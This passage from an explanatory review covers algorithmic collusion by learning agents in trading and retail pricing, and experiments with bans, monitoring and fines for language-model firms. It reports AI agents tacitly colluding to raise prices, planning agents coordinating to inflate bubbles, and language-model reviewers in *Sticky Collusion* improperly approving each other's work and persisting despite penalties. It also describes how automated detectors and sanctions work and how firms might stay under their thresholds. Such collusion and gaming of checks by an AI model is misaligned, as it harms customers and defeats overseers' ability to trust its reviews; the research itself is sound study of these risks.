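In the market with little noise, each speculator earned about 54 and the inattentive investors lost about 108. With much more noise, each speculator earned the same, but the inattentive investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. The market maker broke even in both cases. Most of the speculators' profits are the ordinary reward for better information. If collusion raised profits by 10% in the market with little noise, it accounts for about 5 of each speculator's 54. More collusion meant less accurate prices and a less liquid market, in which a given order moves the price further.

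Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion when there is no agreement or intent. That objection would apply to all tacit collusion. The learning bias is harder to classify. Dou and colleagues count it as collusion because the agents earn extra profits and could each gain in the short term by trading more at the other's expense. They acknowledge that it might not count under Calvano's stricter definition, since the agents don't punish each other.

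It is less clear whether real trading software would learn to do the same. Runs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, which at one period per second, nonstop, is almost eight months to about 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such software in simulated markets before using it. Goldstein adds that simulation results should carry over to real markets because algorithms, unlike people, cannot distinguish the two. But the agents' behaviour also depends on the market they trained in, and den Boer and colleagues cite evidence that collusion between pricing agents broke down when the agents were moved to a different market. Market data can't yet settle the question because, as Goldstein notes, researchers don't know which traders use which algorithms.

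Learning agents can also harm a market without gaining from it. In *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025), when many agents traded together, they earned less than fully informed rational traders would, because each agent's experiments added noise to the prices the others were learning from. The market was also less efficient and less liquid than the rational benchmark. A regulator that looked only for unusually high profits would miss this harm.

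### Speculators that plan ahead

The agents described so far react to past results. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports on a follow-up study in which AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who chase rising prices. The speculators in this study, by the same three researchers, anticipate how their trades will affect the market later. Goldstein describes the pattern:

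1. Good news raises an asset's true value.
2. The speculators buy together and push the price above that value.
3. Other investors see the price rising and buy too.
4. The speculators sell at the inflated price, which then falls back to the true value.

Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, explains why collusion to create a bubble is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Suppose the true value is 110 and the speculators have driven the price to 125. Each now wants to sell before the others do, so the plan tends to break down just when it becomes profitable. Punishment is also weak if no large bubble forms. The planning agents still learned to coordinate without communicating, using a more elaborate version of the price triggers. They created bubbles when many investors chased prices, and they could also drive prices too low.

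These speculators collude by trading too much at first, whereas the reactive agents trade too little, so a regulator watching for informed traders who hold back would miss the speculators. The harm also differs, because bubbles make prices more volatile and the market more fragile.

### Market makers that keep spreads wide

Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, used Q-learning algorithms as market makers. The algorithms learned to adjust their prices for the risk of trading with better-informed customers, but they also charged more than the competitive price. This markup was larger when the algorithms received noisier feedback about what their prices earned. For that reason, it was also larger when no customer was better informed, even though market makers then face less risk. Spreads rose more when the risk from informed customers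 increased than they fell when it decreased, so customers did not get the full benefit of lower risk.

Punishment is an unlikely explanation, since these algorithms did not keep track of past prices. Colliard, in *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive*, says that they stop exploring too soon because noise makes it hard to tell whether a lower price would be more profitable. An earlier abstract by Colliard supports this explanation, reporting that a lone market maker charged less than the monopoly price. The market maker had nobody to collude with, so its error must have come from learning.

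Other methods produce similar results. According to *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), Cont and Xiong found that market makers using deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, also settled on spreads above the competitive benchmark. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022) found that high spreads could be the most likely outcome for Q-learning agents even when the lowest spread was the only Nash equilibrium. However, an earlier version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* found that the markup shrank as the number of market makers grew.

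### Rules on price steps and memory

Exchanges set a tick size, the smallest step by which prices can differ. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) describes a study in which tacit collusion between market-making algorithms depended strictly on the tick size and the coarseness of the price grid.

The tick size can determine whether undercutting is profitable. Suppose two market makers split the customers equally and each earns a margin of 25 cents per trade. If the tick size is 12.5 cents, a market maker that undercuts the other by one tick doubles its trades but halves its margin, so it gains nothing. If the tick size is 1 cent, it earns 24 cents on twice as many trades and nearly doubles its profit. A large tick size can therefore protect a wide spread even if nobody punishes undercutting. The 25-cent margin is then a Nash equilibrium of a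 single round, so it would not count as supracompetitive, although customers pay far more than they would with a smaller tick size.

Smaller steps may not be enough to end collusion, since a finer price grid only weakened it in Calvano's pricing simulations.

A regulator could also restrict what algorithms remember. Dou and colleagues warn that this might deter punishment but worsen the learning bias. In their simulated market with little noise, removing the previous price from the agents' memory eliminated the extra profit. In a noisy market, the agents already make almost no use of past prices, so the same rule would probably do little. The regulator would therefore need to know how noisy the market is.

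### Language models as investors

Agents built on language models may coordinate less well than Q-learning agents in financial decisions. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of agent as investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. The Q-learning agents coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. The language models identified the structure of the problem but held different beliefs about it, which weakened coordination. However, this is only indirect evidence about trading, and language models that set retail prices have often kept them high.

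*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that traders running on the same model may make the same mistakes. A market can work well despite individual traders' mistakes if those mistakes are independent. The Q-learning speculators' mistakes were not, since they all avoided large orders.

### How trading differs from retail pricing

Noise, anonymity and speed affect punishment and learning biases differently:

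| Feature of trading | Effect on collusion by punishment | Effect on a shared learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders from other traders | hinders it, because they hide cheating | strengthens it |
| Anonymity | hinders it, unless prices reveal what rivals did | little, because nobody needs to watch rivals |
| Speed | helps, because punishment follows sooner | unclear, since more rounds help only if agents keep exploring |

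An online seller can usually look up a rival's price, but a trader may see only the combined effect of everyone's orders. *Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?* (2022) notes that punishment is hard even to identify when competitors' actions are invisible, especially with many agents. Dou's speculators can sustain collusion without identifying the cheater, but they have to punish everyone, including themselves. Frequent trading helps them collude, as frequent repricing helps sellers, and the review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) lists trading frequency as an important factor.

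To tell whether an asset's price moved too far, traders also need to know what the asset was worth. Dou's speculators learn this after every period because each asset expires. Shares don't expire, so traders would probably find this kind of punishment harder to sustain with shares than with options that are about to expire.

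## Experiments that compare imposed rules with no rules

In most simulations of pricing and trading, the agents have no rule against collusion. To compare designed and emergent conduct directly, researchers have to run the same agents in the same market with and without a rule. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, did this with language models acting as firms. They tested a written ban on collusion and a system of monitoring and fines. Other researchers have tried hidden penalties, different market formats and changes to the agents.

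### The market and the measure of collusion

The experiment builds on the one by Lin and co-authors, in which two firms divided a market by each dropping the product that the other could make more cheaply. Firm 1 makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. In every round, each firm chooses how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. The price of a product is $100 minus half the total quantity on sale. Firms see past prices, quantities and profits but cannot exchange messages.

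The table shows what two profit-maximising firms would do in this market if they competed, and what they would do if they divided it.

| | Units of cheaper product per firm | Units of dearer product per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7 | 26.7 | $63.33 | $1,444 |
| Division | 60 | 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 |

Dividing the market earns each firm an extra $356 per round. Customers pay more and buy less, which costs them $889 per round in total.

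Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measure how far the firms have divided the market. They use two quantities:

- *Concentration* is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product. It is 0.5 if both firms sell the same amount and 1 if one firm sells everything.
- *Specialisation* is the standard deviation of a firm's two quantities divided by their average. It is 0 if the firm sells equal amounts of both products and 1 if it sells only one.

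Even competing firms specialise a little, because each sells more of the product it makes cheaply. In this market, concentration under competition is 0.54 and specialisation is 0.27. Complete division of the market raises both to 1, which is 86% and 267% above their competitive levels. The researchers use these percentage increases to assign each run a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). A run reaches tier 4 if concentration is more than 80% above its competitive level or specialisation is more than 150% above. Somewhat lower increases also qualify for tier 4 if both measures are high.

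The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, which makes six pairings. Each pairing had 15 runs with no rule, 15 with the ban and 15 with fines, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

### How the ban and the fines work

The ban is a notice in each firm's prompt that prohibits coordinating quantities, specialising in some products while leaving others to a rival, and holding back output to raise prices. The notice warns that someone may monitor the firm's decisions, but a firm that breaks the ban faces no penalty.

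The system of fines consists of two ordinary programs, neither of which uses a language model. The detector looks for four warning signs in the public market data:

1. The firms change their quantities sharply in the same direction at the same time.
2. The firms' quantities stay unusually close to each other for several rounds.
3. One firm dominates a product.
4. A firm concentrates on one product.

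If the detector finds enough evidence, the enforcement program first gives the firm a warning, which carries no fine. If the pattern continues, the program takes 35% of the firm's profit in a round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum fine of $200. The last step is suspension, in which the firm may not produce for a fixed period, such as five rounds. After two clean rounds, a firm earns a credit that it can use to lower its fine by one level.

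The enforcement program can take only the steps listed in a public rule file, and it logs each one. It never changes the quantities that firms choose. Every prompt includes the firm's own status, its rival's status, and instructions for returning to good standing.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues motivate this design with a condition under which sanctions are enough to deter collusion:

*pS* ≥ Δπ

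Here Δπ is a firm's gain per round from collusion ($356 in this market), *p* is the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, and *S* is the loss the firm expects if sanctioned. A 35% fine takes $630 from a firm that earns $1,800, so it deters the firm if it expects at least a 56% chance of paying. A 100% fine takes the whole $1,800, so a 20% chance is enough.

The condition compares the gain from one round with the whole sanction, so it can make deterrence look easier than it is. A firm that colludes for five rounds before anyone acts gains about $1,780, so even a certain loss of a full round's profit would only leave it about even.

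### What the ban and the fines achieved

| | No rule | Written ban | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (tier 4) | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Concentration above competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above competitive level | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

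The fines lowered the average tier in all six pairings. When the researchers treat each pairing as a single observation, a result this consistent has about a 3% probability of occurring by chance, the lowest possible with six pairings.

The ban had no reliable effect. It lowered the average tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that designers should change the incentives around agents instead of relying on agents to follow written principles.

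The fines worked mostly by correcting firms after they had broken the rules. The program imposed at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, and the first took effect around the fifth round on average. Across all runs it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, or about eight sanctions per run. If the threat alone had deterred the firms, the program would have issued few sanctions. A regulator that copied this system would therefore have to keep monitoring and fining firms.

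### What the collusion tier leaves out

The detector and the collusion tier both rely on concentration and specialisation, so the fines push firms directly towards a better score. The notices also do this by advising firms under review to diversify across products. Advice alone probably does not explain the result, since the written ban also prohibited specialisation and had little effect. But the experiment did not include a version with notices but no fines, which would have separated the two effects.

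A good score also does not guarantee low prices. Suppose each firm makes 30 units of each product. Each product then sells for $70, the same price as when the firms divide the market completely, and each firm earns $1,500, which is more than under competition. Yet neither firm specialises or dominates a product, so the run would be in tier 0. The detector might detect that the firms' quantities are suspiciously similar, but this would not change the tier.

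Profits fell by 16% with the fines, but this was measured after subtracting the fines themselves, so it overstates how much competition increased. The paper's pooled results do not include the prices customers paid.

The researchers also tuned the fines in pilot runs. They compared several versions in the same market, dropped those that failed to reduce severe collusion, and tested the best on a second model. They then fixed the settings and collected new runs for the reported results, which kept lucky pilot runs out of the results. But they had fitted the fines to this market, and the paper describes no similar search for the best wording of the ban. Such tuning is feasible for a small set of candidate rules, even though finding a useful social law is NP-complete in general.

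Because the experiment had only two firms with known costs, the designers could also calculate exactly how much each firm would sell under competition. A regulator would have to estimate this, and a detector using a wrong estimate could fine firms for legitimately specialising in products they make more cheaply than their rivals. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds, and that the system needs testing with three or more firms and with firms that can talk to each other.

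### Penalties for agents that already collude

In *Institutional AI*, the fines apply from the first round. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) examines a remedy introduced only after agents have started to collude. Its two language-model agents check each other's work rather than compete in a market, and they collude by approving work without the evidence that a rule requires. They have an incentive to do this because approving sound work earns a reward, but a technical limit prevents them from exchanging the full evidence.

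Cahyono saved 45 histories in which both agents had developed this habit, 15 for each of three models, and continued each history under different conditions. Most pairs kept colluding after they learned that the reward had stopped. A penalty for each improper approval had no significant effect in any of the three models. Adding an explanation of what the agents had done wrong reduced collusion from 83% to 19% of episodes in one model, but collusion remained above 80% in the other two.

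Removing the cause worked much better. When Cahyono lifted the technical limit, the agents read the full evidence and approved deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Erasing both agents' memories also ended the collusion. Replacing one agent did not, because the remaining agent usually kept approving work improperly, and many pairs soon colluded again if the reward continued.

The deterrence condition helps explain why fines worked in one experiment and the penalty failed in the other. Cahyono's penalty was a certain loss of 10 points, but an approval usually earned 10 points. *pS* therefore equaled Δπ, and an agent that stopped approving sound work would have earned nothing either way. In the market experiment, a firm could lose $1,800 for a gain of $356.

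The experiments differ in other ways that may matter as much. The fines began early, often before the firms had colluded successfully for many rounds. The firms also received an explanation and could always comply easily by selling both products. Cahyono's agents could obey the rule only by rejecting work they had good reason to think was sound. Because these differences occur together, we cannot tell from the two studies which was decisive.

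It is also uncertain whether established price collusion would be equally persistent. Cahyono tried two market settings, but even new agents did not price competitively there, so it was impossible to tell whether high prices persisted because of past collusion or would have occurred anyway.

### A warning, a hidden penalty and an extra seller

Garra tested three remedies for high prices in the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as both sellers. The agents received one of the two prompts from Fish and colleagues' experiment, which stress either long-run profit or the extra sales from a lower price. The table shows average prices over the last 50 of 300 periods.

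| Remedy | Price with profit prompt | Price with undercutting prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning about a regulator | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.39 |

The warning was that a regulator was watching the market and might penalise persistently high prices. With the profit prompt, the warning removed more than half of the price increase, whereas the ban in *Institutional AI* had almost no effect on average. Prices still ended above the competitive level in six of seven runs.

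The hidden penalty follows a model of cartel enforcement by the economist Joseph Harrington. A program tracks how far prices have been above the competitive level over the last 25 periods and assumes that the probability of detection rises with this gap. It multiplies this probability by each seller's total recent overcharges and subtracts the result from the profit that the agent sees. The agents don't know about the formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they suspected a regulator.

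The table applies Garra's formula to a few prices to show what the penalty can and cannot deter. Each row assumes that both sellers have long charged the same price in a market of 100 customers.

| Price | Profit per seller before penalty | Penalty | Profit after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 22.3 | 0 | 22.3 |
| 1.65 | 28.9 | 2.1 | 26.9 |
| 1.93 (monopoly) | 33.7 | 16.3 | 17.4 |

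The penalty makes the monopoly price less profitable than competition, but a moderate price increase is still more profitable, so fully rational sellers could collude at around 1.65. Garra's agents ended up lower, at 1.51 with the profit prompt. They may have reacted to disappointing profits without finding the most profitable price. If so, better agents might respond less to the same penalty.

Unlike most of Cahyono's agents, these agents changed their behaviour without being given an explanation. One likely reason is that a seller can try a lower price and see its profit rise, while Cahyono's agents usually earned no more by obeying the rule.

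The third remedy added a seller that ignored its rivals and picked a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 in each period. An additional seller lowers the competitive price to 1.39 even if it has no effect on collusion, but the agents' prices fell below 1.39 as well. The extra seller resembles a planted committed agent, although its price varies slightly. Somebody would have to supply real products at these prices, which is a much larger intervention than a fine. Garra adds that a regulator should not necessarily want prices below the competitive level.

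The experiment used one model and only seven runs for each combination of prompt and remedy, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Without any remedy, switching from the profit prompt to the undercutting prompt lowered prices by 0.33, more than either the warning or the hidden penalty did. But sellers write their own prompts and have little reason to choose one that reduces their earnings.

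### Platforms that reward price cuts

An online marketplace can also discourage collusion by choosing which products to show customers. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) examines rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut their prices. Unlike fines, which make it more expensive to join a cartel, these rules make it more profitable to break one.

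A simplified rule of this kind can stop even very patient sellers from keeping the price high. In the two-price market from the first section, a seller that undercuts gains 7 once and loses 9 in every later round, so the high price lasts if the discount factor is at least 0.44.

1. Suppose the platform sends all customers to the seller that cut its price first for one more round, even if the rival matches the cut. The seller now gains 7 twice before the losses begin, and the high price lasts only if the discount factor is at least 0.66.
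2. Suppose the platform favours that seller for as long as it keeps its price low. The seller then earns 32 in every round instead of 25. Undercutting always pays, however patient the sellers are.

Johnson and colleagues show theoretically that rules requiring little information can benefit customers greatly even if sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. In simulations with pricing algorithms, they also found benefits for customers and the platform, but these may require more sophisticated rules that take past behaviour into account and treat sellers unequally. Such rules led to low prices because they kept the algorithms from taking turns serving customers and sharing the profits.

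*Stackelberg POMDP* (2022), which uses machine learning to search for a display rule, notes that treating sellers unequally by showing fewer of them can lower prices but leaves customers with less variety. In its model, the platform must commit to a rule before the sellers adapt, as in off-line design. For each candidate rule, a program trains two Q-learning sellers and then freezes their strategies, so that the rule can be evaluated by how sellers respond to it. The platform does not know the sellers' costs, so it needs one rule that encourages competition whether costs are high or low. The model therefore avoids one of the unrealistic assumptions behind the detector in *Institutional AI*, that the designers know the costs and can calculate the competitive outcome from them.

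A platform's interests may also differ from those of its customers. If it earns a commission on sales, lower prices could increase its revenue by attracting buyers, or could reduce it. A rule that works in theory protects customers only if the platform has a reason to adopt it.

### Advertising and auctions

In some market formats, coordination between sellers can benefit customers. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), two learning sellers choose both their prices and their bids for advertising space, and they coordinate on prices below the competitive level. Both sellers save money by bidding less for advertising, and these lower costs make lower prices more profitable, because lower prices attract more customers to the platform.

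The platform lost advertising revenue from this coordination. Raising the reserve price, the lowest bid it accepts, left it worse off because the algorithms shifted further towards low bids. Sellers and customers both gained at the platform's expense. Nobody imposed a rule against collusion, and the result depended entirely on what the sellers could coordinate on.

Auction designers face a similar choice. Garra cites a 2022 study by Banchio and Skrzypacz that found collusion among Q-learning agents in first-price auctions. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidding below the item's value does not lower the price a winner pays. A bidder in a single auction therefore cannot do better than to bid its true value.

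Second-price auctions remove one reason for low bids, but theory does not rule out collusion in them. Suppose an item is worth $10 to each of two bidders. If one bids $10 and the other bids nothing, the first gets the item for free, and the second would have to pay $10 to win. Neither gains by changing its bid, and over many auctions they could take turns winning. The competitive outcome, in which both bid $10, is also an equilibrium, so experiments are needed to find out whether learning agents settle on the collusive arrangement.

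### Training agents to have different preferences

Whereas Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues change the agents' incentives, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) change the agents themselves in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, which first appeared in July 2025. They trained two versions of GPT-4o on a small set of solved economic games. The self-interested version learned to maximise its own payoff, while the moral version learned to weigh its own payoff against what would happen if everyone acted as it did, an idea that goes back to Immanuel Kant.

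Neither version learned anything about pricing during this training. The researchers then had the agents set prices in the same two-seller market as Garra's, where the competitive price is 1.47, and used the same two kinds of prompt.

| Sellers | Price with profit prompt | Price with undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained agents | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two self-interested agents | 1.73 | 1.48 |
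| Two moral agents | 1.64 | 1.44 |
| One moral, one self-interested | 1.67 | 1.49 |

Both kinds of training lowered prices, and agents given moral training charged the least. With the profit prompt, moral training removed more than half of the price increase. However, each row is based on at most three runs, and changing the prompt lowered the untrained agents' price more than moral training did.

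The moral agents' low prices are also hard to explain by the preferences they were trained to have. A Kantian seller, which asks what would happen if both sellers did the same, would choose the high price in the two-price market because it yields a profit of 25 rather than 16. It would choose the low price only if it also counted the customers' payoffs, which do not appear in the games used for training. Lu and colleagues regard the low prices as consistent with Kantian preferences, but something else in the training may have caused them. If so, the same training could raise prices in another market.

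Firms may also have little reason to use moral agents. When a moral agent competed with a self-interested one under the profit prompt, the moral agent tended to settle on a price and stay there, while its rival charged slightly less and earned more. A regulator that wanted firms to use agents with certain preferences would have to require all firms to do so and find a way to check that they had.

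### Rules written by hand and rules found by search

Most of these studies compare a few rules that researchers wrote themselves, but a designer can also let a program search for good rules. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026), six language-model agents on a small grid collect materials for two building projects. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminates the agent that has contributed least, so agents can benefit from sabotaging each other.

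The search starts from a simple set of rules. In each of 30 rounds, a language model proposes changes, a program tests each new version in the simulation, and the best versions carry over to the next round. Kumar and colleagues scored every set of rules by the agents' productivity, survival and lack of conflict, and the highest possible score was 0.6. The rules found by search scored 0.556. A set that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from a full description of the game scored 0.332, and three principles requiring agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249.

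The successful rules were concrete. One required agents to deposit useful materials immediately, while agents that followed the general principles spent 62% of their actions on messages and similar social activity. But the comparison favours the search, because it optimised the same score the researchers used to judge the results. The three principles were also not a serious attempt to write rules for this game.

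*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) added two comparison groups, one with no rules and one in which agents could propose rules and vote on them every ten turns. The rules found by search did best in a version of the grid game and in a public goods game. In a trading game, the three approaches did about equally well.

In this public goods game, the common pool grows by half before the players share it equally. The search produced a rule requiring players to contribute everything and pay to punish anyone who contributed less. Agents that wrote their own rules proposed minimum contributions and similar measures, but in 30 runs across the three games they never proposed paying to punish other players.

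The advantage disappeared when Niranjani and colleagues changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter. If six players each contribute 10 tokens, each gets back 7.5. The rules found by search still required full contributions, and they scored 0.477, the worst of the three approaches. Agents that voted on their rules could see that the game had changed, and scored 0.536.

A fixed price cap has the same weakness, because the competitive price moves with costs and demand. A platform rule that rewards price cuts is less exposed because it does not name a price. Niranjani and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by searching for an initial set of rules and then letting agents amend it. In a market, sellers who can amend the rules could vote for a minimum price, and a search that maximised their joint profit would lead to the monopoly price. Neither study included customers or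 anyone else outside the group, so the scores could not measure harm to them.

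## Market data on sellers that use pricing algorithms

In real markets, researchers usually see only the prices, whereas in a simulation they also know which algorithm each seller uses and can calculate the competitive price. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) point out in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* that firms seldom reveal what pricing technology they use or when they adopted it. Researchers therefore have to infer who uses an algorithm, what prices would have been without it, and why prices changed.

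### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations must report every price change to a public authority in real time, which gives both researchers and rival stations detailed price data.

The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain how the team inferred it in a short article that is also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*:

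1. For each station, they tracked the number of price changes per day, the speed of its responses to competitors, and its reactions to oil prices and to local weather.
2. For each of these four measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply.
3. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other.

About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was new. That timing supports the method. But a station that started following its rivals more closely for some other reason would also count as an adopter.

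Stations also chose whether to adopt the software, so its effect on margins is hard to isolate. A capable new manager might buy it and also raise margins in other ways. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as an instrument, a variable that affects whether a station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margin. If many had adopted, headquarters was probably helping with the cost, which does not depend on who manages any one station. The method fails if headquarters changed its pricing strategy in other ways when it introduced the software.

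The table shows how margins (the retail price minus the wholesale price) changed.

| Stations | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Average adopter | about +15% |
| Adopter with no local rival | no increase |
| Two or three local stations, only some adopt | no increase |
| Two or three local stations, all adopt | +30% to almost +40% |

The last row gives a range because summaries differ. Clark and Ershov give almost 40%, while a webinar notice, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30%. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) still quotes the increases of 9% and 28% given in a 2020 draft and says that they "strongly suggest" collusion.

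### Did the stations collude?

The software seems to have changed how stations compete. If it had raised profits only in other ways, such as by predicting demand better, margins would also have risen at stations without rivals, and they did not. In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues even found that the highest prices at those stations fell.

Where all the local stations had adopted pricing algorithms, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This resembles punishment for undercutting, but a competing station would also be expected to match the cut to avoid losing customers to a cheaper neighbour.

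The 2021 draft also reports that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the algorithms needed time to learn to collude. A year contains about 105,000 five-minute rounds, far fewer than the 850,000 that Q-learning agents typically need in simulations, but developers say their software first trains on past data. The evidence for the delay is limited because the draft's data end in December 2018 and most stations adopted in mid-2017, which leaves roughly six months of higher margins.

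Rival stations may also have bought the same software. A shared program could coordinate their prices directly, which would call for a different remedy. Clark and Ershov note that the data don't show which program each station used, and they know of no direct evidence of anti-competitive behaviour by any brand or software company.

### Online retailers that reprice at different speeds

According to *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023), a seller that reacts faster than its rivals can raise prices without collusion. Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that category.

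| Retailers | How often they changed prices | Prices for the same products |
|---|---|---|
| Two | within the hour | lowest, at the fastest retailer |
| One | daily | 10% above the fastest retailer |
| Two | weekly, early on Sunday | about 30% above the fastest retailer |

The fastest retailers quickly followed when slower ones changed their prices, which suggests that software was applying a fixed rule.

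To see why repricing speed matters, suppose two sellers have no costs. Each sells 42 units, minus 3 for every dollar of its own price and plus 2 for every dollar of the other's. One can change its price only once a week, while the other reacts at once.

| How the sellers set prices | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the same time | $10.50 | $10.50 | $331 | $331 |
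| Fast seller makes its most profitable reply | $12 | $11 | $336 | $363 |
| Fast seller always charges $3 less | $18 | $15 | $324 | $495 |
| Joint monopoly | $21 | $21 | $441 | $441 |

In the second row, the fast seller's most profitable reply is always $7 plus a third of the slow seller's price. If the slow seller charges $10.50, the fast one does too. If the slow seller raises its price to $12, the fast one goes up to $11, and both earn more than before. The slow seller gains little from cutting its price because the fast one would follow immediately. The fast seller always charges whatever earns it the most at that moment, and neither seller threatens or punishes the other.

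The regret audit proposed by Hartline and colleagues would therefore pass the fast seller. It would find a small regret for the slow seller, which would have earned $341 by charging $10.67 if the fast seller's price had stayed at $11. An auditor who acted on this result would blame the slow seller.

The third row uses a rule from Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms*, which describes a retailer whose software always undercuts its rival by $3. The rival gains almost nothing by cutting its price, even though the rule looks competitive. The slow seller does best by charging $18, even though it earns less than under ordinary competition. The fast seller earns more than its share of joint monopoly profit. It could earn slightly more by responding with $13 instead of $15, so the rule works only if the software always follows it.

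In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) use theory and simulations to show that one fast seller that commits to a pricing rule for several periods can raise prices on its own, even if its rival ignores the future and so could not sustain collusion. Customers can end up worse off than under full collusion. MacKay told WTOP in *What’s ‘algorithmic coercion’* (2026) that the research did not look at which companies do this, so how often it happens is unknown.

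Brown and MacKay's retail data are consistent with the theory but don't prove it. Slow retailers might instead charge more because their customers are loyal or compare fewer prices. Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the retailers' prices and market shares to estimate what would happen if all five set prices simultaneously. They estimated that the differences in technology raise average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lower customers' gains from trade by 4%. Nobody has observed these five retailers competing at equal speed, so the estimate depends on the model.

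The German result fits only part of this theory. In the example, a single fast seller is enough to raise prices, but German margins did not rise when only one of two stations adopted a pricing algorithm. Brown and MacKay suggest that the stations may have colluded or both committed to automatic responses. In their model, when every seller's software reacts to its rivals' prices, simple rules can sustain even the monopoly price without punishment.

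Pricing algorithms might make collusion less likely, because if prices stay fairly high even when cooperation breaks down, sellers have less to fear from a price war.

### Price wars and resets on online marketplaces

Many small sellers on marketplaces such as Amazon use repricing tools, programs that adjust a product's price whenever a competitor's price changes. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, the economist Leon Musolff compared prices before and after sellers adopted these tools. Customers benefited at first, because adopters cut their own prices by 17% and market prices fell by almost 10%.

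Companies that sell these tools responded with "resetting" strategies. Suppose two sellers' programs keep undercutting each other by a few cents until a $20 product sells for $12. One program then raises its price back to $20. The other seller now earns more at $19.90 than at $12, so its program raises its price too, and the undercutting starts again.

Musolff found that when a seller adopted such a strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. If both effects applied in full to the same market, a price of $100 would first fall to about $90 and then return to about $101. Resets would then cancel the benefit to customers without raising prices much above their original level. The outcome is worse for customers in Musolff's model of sellers that delegate pricing to software, where the average price over the cycle equals the monopoly price.

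Price cycles were rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool. Musolff warns that they could become much more common if the available tools stay the same. Resets are easier to attribute to design than the high prices in Q-learning simulations, because a software company deliberately built the strategy. Sellers who buy the software benefit from the strategy at their customers' expense.

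A commentary in The Sling notes that Amazon repricers don't obviously share sensitive information between competitors. Yet their makers advertise that the tools "avoid price wars" and look for chances to raise prices once a seller has won the Buy Box, the offer that Amazon shows most prominently.

A marketplace that also sells its own products may use similar methods. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it used a secret algorithm to find products for which rivals tended to match its prices. A seller with this information could raise its prices on those products with less risk of losing customers.

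Repricing tools can also raise prices by accident. Brown and MacKay describe a bookseller on Amazon that set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. Starting at $100, the book would take about 52 rounds to reach its eventual price of nearly $24 million. As with the GPT sellers in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the high price did not indicate successful collusion.

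### Batteries that share bidding software

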